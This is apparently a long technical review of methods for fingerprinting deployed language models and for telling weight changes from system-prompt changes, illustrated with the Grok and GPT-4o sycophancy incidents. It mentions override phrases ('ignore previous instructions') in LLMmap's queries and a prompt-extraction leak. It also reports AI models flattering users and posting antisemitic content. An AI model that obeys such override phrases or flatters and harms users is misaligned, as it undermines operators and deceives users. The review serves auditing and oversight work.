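Suppose two models are deployed with the same 30 system prompts, each used equally often, and both models give long answers under 15 of them. A long answer is then no evidence for either model. If the first model uses the words "I can't provide" to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions under 27 of the prompts, and the second under only 3, those words favour the first model by nine to one. A classifier trained on such responses can learn to rely on the refusal and ignore the length.

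### Eight questions for 42 models

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) took this approach, identifying a model from its answers to eight fixed questions. Zhang and colleagues later used the tool to audit resellers.

A question helps identify a model if its answers differ between models but stay similar when one model's settings change. "What's your name?" often fails the second condition because many system prompts assign a name. Answers to "Who created you?" depended less on the system prompt.

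Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate questions, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT, and chose eight with a greedy search. At each step, they trained a classifier with each remaining candidate added to the set, then kept the question that improved accuracy most. Seven of the final eight ask who created the model, which model it is, how large its training dataset is, when its data ends, how to build a bomb, whether climate change is a pressing issue and whether 9/11 was real. The eighth is a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Three of the eight also tell the model to ignore its previous instructions.

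A false answer can still help identify a model. When asked its name, Phi-3-mini outputs "GPT-4", while the medium-sized Phi-3 models correctly output "Phi", so the question helps to tell them apart.

To train the classifier, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each of 42 models. Every application had its own sampling settings and a system prompt, and about a fifth also added retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers used an existing embedding model to convert the questions and answers into vectors that reflect their meaning. They then trained a small neural network to identify the model from the eight question-answer pairs.

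The simulations used 60 system prompts, 30 for training and 30 for testing, so every test prompt was new to the classifier. The search for the best questions also used only training data. With all eight questions, the classifier identified the right model 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for guessing. With only the first three, accuracy was about 90%. Thirty everyday requests drawn at random, such as one for a film recommendation, also gave about 90%, so the fingerprint isn't confined to strange questions.

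A second version of LLMmap turns the answers into a signature and finds the closest match in a database, so users can add new models without retraining. It was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on. For models left out of training, with only their signatures added, accuracy fell to 81%. Accuracy was similar, at 82%, for ten other models that had not been used to choose the questions. The lower figures are probably the better guide to everyday use, because new models appear constantly.

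Deliberate evasion is harder to withstand. Pasquini and colleagues found that a provider who knows what kinds of questions to expect can cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half.

### What thirty test prompts can establish

The paper prints eight of its 60 system prompts. Each gives the model a job, such as bank adviser, library assistant or "growth hacker", in roughly 25 to 50 words. None of the eight requires pirate speech, a fixed opening or a refusal of every other topic, which were the instructions that most damaged planted fingerprints. A prompt that forced the same refusal to all eight questions would give the classifier no information for identifying the model, unless the instruction to ignore earlier instructions overrode that prompt.

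Thirty prompts are also a small sample. Even if LLMmap had made no mistakes under any of them, it could still fail under up to 9.5% of similar prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level. The paper reports accuracy by model but not by system prompt, so a complete failure under one or two prompts might not be noticeable in the average. Failing completely under one of the 30 would lower overall accuracy by only about three percentage points.

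### Which features of the text carry the fingerprint

LLMmap's accuracy doesn't show which features of an answer its classifier uses. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by removing features one at a time. The researchers collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat services (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. The classifier identified the source of a single new response 97.1% of the time. They repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy after each alteration.

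| What the classifier received | Five chat services | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Layout only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
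| (Guessing) | 20% | 25% |

The fingerprint is evidently spread over word choice, layout and content, so a system prompt that removes one of these leaves the others. A rule against headings and lists removes the layout, but not a preference for "certainly" or for long explanations. When Sun and colleagues tested this with the four open models, accuracy was 93.0% when they asked for at most 100 words in a single paragraph and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. However, they added these instructions to the user's question and didn't test a system prompt.

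A more serious limitation is that they trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, and apparently for the length and format tests too. The 91% accuracy on paraphrases therefore shows that paraphrased text still contains information about the model, but not that a classifier trained only on ordinary responses would find it. A verifier who doesn't know the system prompt needs a classifier that works on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. The closest evidence comes from a test on new questions, in which a classifier for the open models trained on one collection of questions was right between 88% and 99% of the time on three others.

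Some features are also much more fragile than others. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, but an instruction to begin with "ANSWER:" would remove that signal.

The study also helps show whether a new system prompt changes the wording more than a new model does, which Usama and Chang's experiments left open. Responses to the same question had an average ROUGE-L of 0.26 when they came from two different chat services and 0.41 when they came from the same one. Usama and Chang's averages for pairs of system prompts ranged from about 0.32 to 0.55, which suggests that a one-sentence system prompt usually changes the wording less than a change of model does. The comparison is rough, because Usama and Chang used other models, shorter responses and temperature 0, which tends to make responses more alike.

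### Random numbers and favourite colours

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) turned this into a test that needs only one-word answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner set ten such tasks, including random letters, animals and cities, a favourite colour and a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He put these 40 questions to 165 models through the routing service OpenRouter, usually 30 times each at temperature 1. Collecting the answers cost about $34.

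To compare two sets of answers, P and Q, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average divergence over the questions.

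The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.14, compared with 0.46 for different models. A verifier can accept a service as genuine if its distance from the reference is below a threshold. At the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts false ones, the error rate, called the equal error rate, was 7.3%. It was 10.6% with eight questions chosen at random from the 40.

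Bruckner also assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was right for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance.

Bruckner used the same system prompt for every request, which required a one-word answer, so none of these figures measures how well the fingerprint survives a different system prompt. The genuine cases behind the 7.3% compare two halves of the same collection, so they mostly measure random variation between samples. A provider's hidden instruction to act as a cheerful children's tutor could well change the model's favourite colour. Bruckner describes the fingerprint as robust to rewording of the questions, but he leaves testing that to future work as well.

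Bruckner's data contain a natural experiment on other configuration changes, because OpenRouter sent requests for 31 of the models to more than one host. He measured how well distances separate genuine from false claims with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine claim has a smaller distance than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from a different host. The data don't show whether a default system prompt contributed to the drop.

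In 10 of 34 pairs of hosts, the supposedly identical models were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this when he writes that these pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. One of his examples is GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service, which at 0.39 were closer than the median pair of different models.

Other researchers are trying to get more information from each answer. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) asks the model for a series of integers in a single response, and *FLIPS* (2026) asks for a sequence built from two symbols and tests how random it is.

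### How answers change when the question changes

A different approach is to alter a question slightly and measure how the answer changes. There is a simple reason to hope that this reduces the effect of a system prompt. Suppose a prompt shifts the vector of every answer by the same amount c, perhaps by adding a polite opening. If y is the vector of the original answer and y′ that of the answer to the altered question, then

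(y′ + c) − (y + c) = y′ − y

and the shift disappears. Real system prompts are less tidy, though, and often affect some answers much more than others.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had another motive for ZeroPrint, their method in *Reading Between the Lines*. They argue that a model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with its input, contains more information about the weights than the output itself. Their proof covers a single unit of a neural network under simplifying assumptions, so it suggests, but does not prove, that the same is true of a whole language model.

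A verifier with black-box access can't calculate the gradient, so ZeroPrint estimates it from pairs of inputs and outputs, which is known as zeroth-order estimation. It takes two code-completion tasks and makes four altered versions of each by replacing some words with similar ones. It sends each of the ten texts to the model 20 times and averages the vectors of the answers. It then finds the matrix J that best fits

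change in answer ≈ J × change in question

and uses J as the fingerprint. If the matrices of two models correlate strongly, the verifier concludes that one model derives from the other.

SetPrint, which Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) present in *SetPrint*, skips the matrix. It swaps neighbouring letters in five words of a programming task and records the change in the answer as a vector dᵢ, scaled to length one. It does this for 16 altered questions and then compares the source model's changes with the suspect's changes d′ᵢ:

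score = (1/16) Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄) · (d′ᵢ − d̄′)

Subtracting the averages d̄ and d̄′ removes whatever all of a model's changes have in common. The score is high if the same misspelling affects both models in the same way. When Han and colleagues shuffled one model's changes so that they no longer matched the other's, performance dropped to chance.

Both teams used LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances that includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models as well as models with a different system prompt. The task is to decide whether a suspect derives from a given source model. The table compares their methods with LLMmap, Gao and colleagues' Hamming test, and TRAP and REEF, which need more access. TRAP uses the source model's internals to optimise a prompt until the model gives a particular reply that other models shouldn't give. REEF reads the internal states of both the source and the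 suspect.

| Method | AUC | Derived models found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| SetPrint | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Hamming test | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 25.3% |

SetPrint performs best among the methods that use only responses, but it still misses about 60% of derived models when false alarms are kept rare. Its lead over ZeroPrint depends on the number of queries. With 14 altered versions of each question, ZeroPrint reached an AUC of 0.778, but it needed 600 responses, compared with 200 for SetPrint.

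Neither paper gives a separate score for the instances whose system prompt changed. The results in the table also cover fine-tuning and other modifications, so either method's score on changed prompts could be much higher or much lower than its overall score.

LLMmap's low score and its 95.3% come from tests with nearly opposite goals. LLMmap is trained to separate Llama-3-70B from a fine-tuned version of it, while LeaFBench would count that pair as a match. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) also used LLMmap to trace derived models to their parents, and LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

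### Starting from the service's own answer

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of these methods under changed system prompts. It also proposes a method that adapts its questions to the service, based on the observation that the service's answer already reflects the hidden prompt. In a small experiment with four models and a system prompt about the software tool Docker, each model's own responses generally scored as the least surprising under that model, in the statistical sense used by API-TAIL.

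AdaptPrint first has another language model write a question that suits the service's subject, and collects the service's answer. It then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

- The candidate answers the same question.
- The candidate receives the first part of the service's answer and continues it. AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the service wrote next, and does this from three different starting points.
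- The service and the candidate both answer a follow-up question, with the service's first answer included in the input.

The candidates run under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which may be very different from the service's own. But a model that continues half a page of terse, bulleted advice tends to keep that style, so the answer passes on some of the hidden prompt's influence without revealing the prompt's text. AdaptPrint scores each pair of responses for similar meaning and shared word sequences, then picks the candidate with the highest total.

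Li and colleagues ran 12 target models under 18 system prompts. Ten of the prompts came from public collections of service prompts and six from LLMmap's own set. The longest was 2,731 characters, if the paper gives lengths in characters. In the first comparison, the older methods used reference fingerprints from one general system prompt and chose among 27 candidates. In the second, the older methods used references from all the system prompts except the one under test, and every method chose among only 12 candidates.

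| Method | One reference prompt, 27 candidates | Many reference prompts, 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrint, three questions | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| AdaptPrint, one question | 56.0–65.7% | 72.2–78.7% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| Hamming test | 7.5% | 4.2% |

AdaptPrint's lead over ZeroPrint shrinks from 32.5 percentage points to 8.8 when ZeroPrint has references from several prompts, and with only one question AdaptPrint does no better than ZeroPrint. Part of ZeroPrint's improvement comes from the smaller pool of candidates, since AdaptPrint, which kept its single neutral prompt, gained between 6 and 16 points from that change alone. The rest of ZeroPrint's 30-point gain probably comes from the extra references, which supports the idea of learning a fingerprint across many system prompts.

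LLMmap scored far below its original 95.3%. Li and colleagues used newer models and mostly longer system prompts, and in the first comparison they gave LLMmap only one reference prompt. We can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed, but the lower scores suggest that the original figure may not hold for other models and prompts.

Fixed questions also cause a practical problem, because many services have filters that block requests outside their subject. One such filter classed 133 of 144 combinations of question and service as off-topic for LLMmap, 112 of 180 for ZeroPrint, and 3 of 54 for AdaptPrint.

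AdaptPrint identified at least 8 of the 12 models under every system prompt. This minimum is better evidence of robustness than an average. Its worst results came from one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long answers lowered its similarity scores. A different formula fixed most of those errors but reduced accuracy across all models to 32.4%. A prompt of 2,731 characters, perhaps 450 words, is still far shorter than those of many commercial chat assistants.

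### Families, versions and copies

These fingerprints also work less well when the models are closely related. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models apart 96.3% of the time. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, its accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. It could tell the 14-billion and 32-billion versions apart only 63.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a smaller model from the same family faces this harder task.

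Questions designed to tell models apart make identification easier. LLMmap reached at least 90% accuracy on 41 of its 42 models, including two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can handle. The exception was Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, and most of the errors confused it with a fine-tuned version of the same model. However, LLMmap had trained on examples of all 42 models. When it had only a model's signature instead, accuracy was 75% for Llama-3.2-1B and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B, and most of the errors confused them with related models.

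Later training can also erase a model's resemblance to its family. Bruckner found that an NVIDIA model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Sun and colleagues trained two unrelated base models, from Meta and Google, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Their classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. A fingerprint may therefore identify the source of the training text rather than the source of the weights. When Grok was left out of the classifier's options, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. A verifier who took that resemblance as proof of a substitution would be making a false accusation.

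Lower-precision copies are probably the hardest case, and these studies barely address them. LeaFBench counts a quantised copy as a match for the original, so a method scores higher by ignoring the difference. LLMmap's 42 models are all distinct releases. Bruckner argues that his one-word answers are sensitive to quantisation, but he didn't test this on copies of known precision.

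## Can an output test tell a changed model from a changed prompt?

An output test can show that a service has changed, but it can rarely show on its own whether the model or the system prompt changed. Suppose a monitor sends a service the same questions every week and one week gets different answers. The monitor controls only the questions, so new weights, an edited system prompt or new sampling settings could each explain the difference.

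A change in temperature is the easiest to identify from outputs. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two candidates for the first token, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. An edited prompt or a new model would almost never square the odds on every question. There is no similar rule for telling new weights from a new system prompt, because either can raise or lower the probability of any token.

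### Detecting tiny changes

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a detector for models behind an API, the interface through which programs query a model. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, which are inputs for which two tokens almost exactly tie as the most probable first token. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by d, then at temperature T

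P(leading token) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At T = 0.01, two tokens in an exact tie each have a probability of 50%. If a change to the model moves d from 0 to 0.05, one token's probability rises to 99.3%. For an ordinary input where d was 2, the same change moves d to 2.05, and the model picks the same token practically every time, before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change in weights becomes impossible to detect with ordinary inputs and, in almost every case, increasingly easy to detect with border inputs.

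Rounding and small irregularities in the servers' arithmetic make exact ties common, though they should otherwise be extremely rare. B3IT looks for them by sending one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. It found at least one of these prompts, called border inputs, on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

B3IT then samples each border input 50 times as a reference, and at each later check draws three responses to each of five border inputs. When two tokens are equally likely, three draws all give the same token a quarter of the time, so a single input would be unreliable. The method therefore measures a distance for each input, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, and averages it over all five. For even ties, the distance averages 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if the model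 now always picks one of the two tokens.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models after fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, B3IT's AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.61 for Gao and colleagues' Hamming test at the same price. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning.

A prompt edit alone would very probably trigger B3IT too. The system prompt affects the scores of both tied tokens, and even a one-word edit is unlikely to shift them by exactly the same amount. Chauvin and colleagues list system prompt changes among the events they want to detect, although their controlled experiments altered only weights. Their null hypothesis is that the weights are the same, so an alarm after a prompt edit would formally be a false positive. Ties also seem to depend on more than the weights. If an input was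 a border input on one host's copy of a model, its odds of being one on another host's copy were only 2.4 times those of other inputs.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They confirmed the cause of only one, and they learned it from the public changelog of the host, Together AI, rather than from the outputs. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement of DeepSeek-V3-0324, and the paper does not explain the remaining five.

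The input token counts that Gao and colleagues used to compare templates can also help detect a changed prompt. If the reported count for the same question jumps from 10 to 400 in the week that the ties break, the provider has probably added a system prompt.

### Detecting changes that matter

Most customers don't care whether a tie has broken. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for changes in behaviour, which are closer to what customers care about. The test scores each response between 0 and 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and checks whether the distribution of scores has moved by more than a tolerance ε.

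The test also solves a problem with repeated checks. A monitor that runs a separate test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Richter and colleagues instead treat the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on being able to tell the current model's scores from the baseline's. After t prompts, the gambler has

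wealth = Πᵢ [1 + φ(bᵢ) − φ(b′ᵢ)] / e^ε

where bᵢ and b′ᵢ are the scores of the baseline and the current model on prompt i, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers how to tell them apart. If the behaviour has moved by no more than ε, no betting strategy can expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The test raises an alarm at that point.

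Suppose φ(bᵢ) exceeds φ(b′ᵢ) by 0.1 on every prompt. The wealth passes 20 after 33 prompts with ε = 0.0038, and after 156 with ε = 0.076. Richter and colleagues used both tolerances. The smaller is the distance in toxicity scores between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the same model with different sampling settings, and the larger is the distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version trained to refuse less.

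A prompt edit triggers this test only if it moves the chosen score far enough. An instruction to insult people would probably trigger a toxicity monitor, but an instruction to use bullet points probably would not. An alarm from this test is therefore better evidence than an alarm from B3IT that a change matters, but it is no better at showing whether the model or the prompt changed.

Raising the tolerance doesn't solve this. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, to the distance between Llama-3 with plain prompts and Llama-3 with prompts that included worked examples, so that a prompting difference of that size would not trigger the test. Llama-3's average score on a standard measure of translation quality was 0.168 with plain prompts and 0.177 with examples. A different model, Aya-23-8B, scored 0.297, and the test nearly always detected it within 100 samples.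 But a substitute model that changed the scores as little as the worked examples did would also have passed. The tolerance separates large changes from small ones, and a system prompt can easily change the outputs more than a new model does.

### Identifying a model together with its prompt

*FLIPS*, the method based on random sequences of two symbols, identifies an instance, which it defines as a model's exact weights together with its system prompt and sampling settings. It is meant for a regulator who has evaluated one instance and wants to check that a service is running it.

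*FLIPS* has the model write 500 random symbols, converts them into bits and calculates 57 statistics, many from a standard suite for testing random-number generators. A classifier uses these statistics to predict which instance wrote the symbols. The benchmark has 237 instances, which are 25 models in different configurations. Each model appears at four temperatures without a system prompt and again with four system prompts, and some also appear in lower-precision or uncensored versions. With 32 queries, *FLIPS* identified the right instance 77% of the time, while LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, reached at most 33%. These figures are corrected, because a data leak inflated the results in the paper's first version. That version's method scored 96.2% with eight queries, but only 24.6% without the leak.

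*FLIPS* chose an instance with the wrong system prompt in 16.8% of cases, compared with 67.4% for random guessing, and it got the underlying model wrong only about 1% as often as guessing would. This is good evidence that outputs can be enough to distinguish a new prompt on the same model from a new model, at least when the verifier has already recorded every possible configuration. The errors partly reflect how similar some prompts were. Two of them differed only in whether they described the user as "Conservative" or "Liberal".

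An edited prompt in a real product will almost always be new to the verifier, and *FLIPS* performs much worse on new instances. When the researchers left 10% of instances out of the database, it recognised only 41% of the samples from those instances as new, and 77% of the samples it flagged as new came from instances already in the database. For 91% of the samples from missing instances, the closest match in the database differed in just one respect, such as the system prompt or the precision. A monitor might therefore correctly conclude that the model was the same but miss the prompt edit. The four test prompts were under 100 words each, so it isn't clear whether these results would hold for a commercial prompt of several thousand words.

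### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. xAI then announced that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

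An outside observer could reasonably have suspected a prompt change. A system prompt accompanies every question, so an instruction about one topic can affect answers about all the others, and a company can add one in minutes. But the outputs couldn't prove this, because a short round of training can also teach a model a specific response, as planted fingerprints show. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible, and nobody could determine this from the answers.

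xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July this misled observers as much as it helped them. Over the July 4 weekend, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, xAI added a published instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised or invoked Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The published edit looked like the obvious cause.

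xAI later blamed something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had gone live at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement in NDTV. A post from Grok's account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, describes experiments that removed parts of the instructions to find the harmful ones. They identified three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Willison found that the first of these had never appeared in the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand.

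An observer who relied on the published prompts would therefore have blamed a line that isn't on xAI's list. xAI's account could be incomplete, since the company had an interest in clearing its model, and the published line may have contributed. But removing lines one at a time is the right experiment because it changes the prompt while the weights stay fixed, though outsiders couldn't run it without the full prompt.

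A weekly set of neutral questions might also have missed the July episode. According to the post, the instructions made Grok reinforce whatever views users had expressed in the thread, so a question in a new conversation could have produced a normal answer.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

In the ChatGPT case, both the weights and the system prompt changed within five days, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance.

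Daily measurements of flattery would have shown a rise by Friday and, if the prompt edit worked as OpenAI describes, a sharp fall on Sunday night. OpenAI did not withdraw the new model until the following day, so the fall could easily have been mistaken for the withdrawal. During the rollout and the rollback, two users asking the same question could also have received answers from models with different weights.

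Even OpenAI's explanations differed. An April post by Willison (2025) quotes an employee, Aidan McLaughlin, as writing that "we originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". The post compares two leaked prompts, the earlier of which included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Fortune (2025) attributes the leak to a hacker who claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions. In its full account, published days later, OpenAI instead blamed training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

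A changed model and a changed prompt could both contribute to a change in outputs. Suppose the old model flattered users in 10% of replies, whether it had a plain prompt or one telling it to match the user's tone, while the new model did so in 15% of replies under the plain prompt and 50% under the other. Removing the tone instruction would then fix most of the problem, but so would restoring the old weights. A successful prompt edit therefore doesn't show that the prompt alone caused the behaviour.

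### Scores for a model and prompt together

A refusal rate or bias score describes a model and its system prompt together. In Gupta and Buryi's experiment, Claude gave users less encouragement to hide neurodivergent traits than GPT-5 did whenever both models had the same system prompt. But GPT-5 with explicit directives in its system prompt gave less encouragement than Claude with no system prompt. Someone who compared a product built on GPT-5 with a published score for Claude could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

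The same problem affects tests run before a launch. OpenAI writes that its evaluations of the sycophantic update generally looked good, though none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. Its account doesn't mention which system prompt the evaluations used. If that prompt differed from the one that went live, good results would have been weak evidence of how the product would behave.

A regulator who uses *FLIPS* to look up earlier evaluation results could similarly retrieve a safety score for the right model under the wrong system prompt, since the method picks an instance with the wrong prompt about one time in six. A score is more useful when it comes with its full system prompt and sampling settings. Scores under several plausible prompts are better still, because they show how much the result depends on the prompt.

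### Comparing three endpoints

A monitor can narrow down the cause of a change by sending the same questions to three endpoints: the product, with its hidden system prompt; the API, where the monitor supplies the system prompt; and a dated version of the model, which the developer promises not to change. OpenAI, for example, offers both "gpt-4o-mini" and the dated "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The monitor compares each endpoint's answers with earlier answers from the same endpoint, because the product's system prompt makes its answers differ from the API's even when nothing has changed.

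| What changed | Likely cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Product only | New system prompt | New weights or sampling settings in the product alone |
| Product and bare API | New weights | New default prompt or chat template in both |
| All three | New serving software or hardware | A fault in the monitor's own software |
| Bare API only | New weights that the product doesn't use yet | New default prompt in the API |
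| Dated version only | The host redirected the name to another model | A server fault |
| None | No relevant change | A change that the questions don't reveal |

Suppose the monitor asks 200 borderline questions. The product refused 12% of them last week and refuses 31% this week. The bare API's refusal rate goes from 9% to 10%, and the dated version's stays at 9%. If the answers are independent, the product's increase is nearly five times its standard error, and the API's is about a third of its standard error. A new system prompt is the best explanation, especially if the product's tone or layout changed at the same time.

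A monitor can use the methods together. B3IT suits the bare API and the dated version, where the monitor can usually set the temperature to 0 and knows most of the input. If the ties there hold, the weights probably haven't changed. Behaviour scores are more practical for chat products, which seldom let users choose the temperature.

A missed detection can make a changed model look like a changed prompt. If new weights reach both the product and the API, and the test on each has 80% power, both tests will detect the change only 64% of the time, assuming they err independently. In another 16% of cases, only the product test will detect the change, which would wrongly suggest a prompt edit. Repeating the API test before drawing a conclusion makes this mistake less likely.

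The comparison also assumes that the product and the bare API run the same weights. OpenAI describes the April update as a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If the API didn't receive the update, the monitor would have detected a change in the product but not in the API on both April 25 and the night of April 27. The table gives the same likely cause for both changes, although the first came from new weights and the second from a new system prompt.

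## What further access would let a verifier account for the prompt?

The most direct remedy is an endpoint to which the provider adds no system prompt. The verifier then writes the whole input, apart from the chat template's markup, and can give the same text to a reference copy of the model. Developers' APIs come close to this. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for example, updates to the system prompt in the Claude apps don't apply to the Claude API. This helps customers who buy API access, but it can't settle a dispute about a chat app, which may run different weights as well as different instructions. To check the app, the verifier needs the text that the provider puts before the user's question.

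### Published system prompts

Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would publish the system prompts of its Claude apps, as ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports. It also keeps old versions online. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, has versions from October 15, 2025, and January 18, 2026. If the app's answers changed that January, a monitor could run both versions through the API and see whether the edit alone produces a similar change. Outsiders couldn't do this for Grok in July 2025, because one of the harmful lines had never appeared in xAI's published prompts.

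*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The new prompt includes instructions to keep responses brief and to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A text-only fingerprint based on answer length or those words would become less reliable, and a verifier who had read the prompt would know why.

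However, the published text isn't the whole input. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. In an earlier post, Willison pointed out that the published text also omits the model's tool descriptions.

In September 2026, Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which its published prompt no longer mentions. The reply gave detailed rules for using the tool, attributed them to a separate block of text, and listed other blocks for memory, past chats, web search and file creation. The reply is weak evidence on its own because a model can generate false details of this kind, but it is consistent with Anthropic's description and with the much longer leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected.

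Parts of the input also vary between conversations. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a placeholder for the current date and time, and memory functions add details about the user. A verifier who loads the published prompt into a reference copy of the model will therefore get a better comparison than one who uses no prompt, but the unpublished text could still cause any remaining difference.

### A signature in the logits

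A verifier can also look for something in the output that the prompt can't change. A model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, contain such a regularity, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, showed. The last layer produces a vector h of d numbers, and the model multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

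ℓ = W h

The system prompt affects the final hidden vector h but not the output matrix W, which is part of the weights. Suppose a toy model has three tokens, h is a single number, and W is the column (2, 1, −1). If h is 3 under one system prompt, the logits are (6, 3, −3). If h is 0.5 under another, they are (1, 0.5, −0.5). The second logit is half the first under any prompt. In a real model, there are v logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, but they always lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions, where d is the length of h. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that d was about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

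APIs usually return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by the same amount for every token. Subtracting the average from each set removes that difference. To learn a model's subspace, the verifier collects d independent outputs. Any later output from the same model is a weighted sum of these, so the verifier finds the best-fitting sum and checks whether any error remains. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on training checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and found that an output fitted only the checkpoint that had produced it. The test didn't require knowing the input.

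This helps tell a changed model from a changed prompt. If the subspace moves, the weights have changed. If the log-probabilities change but the subspace stays the same, Finlayson and colleagues infer either a new hidden prompt or a partial update that left W alone, which the test can't distinguish. A provider that stored every layer except the output matrix at lower precision would also pass. A mismatch doesn't show that two models are unrelated, because a thief could fine-tune a stolen model slightly so that it no longer matches.

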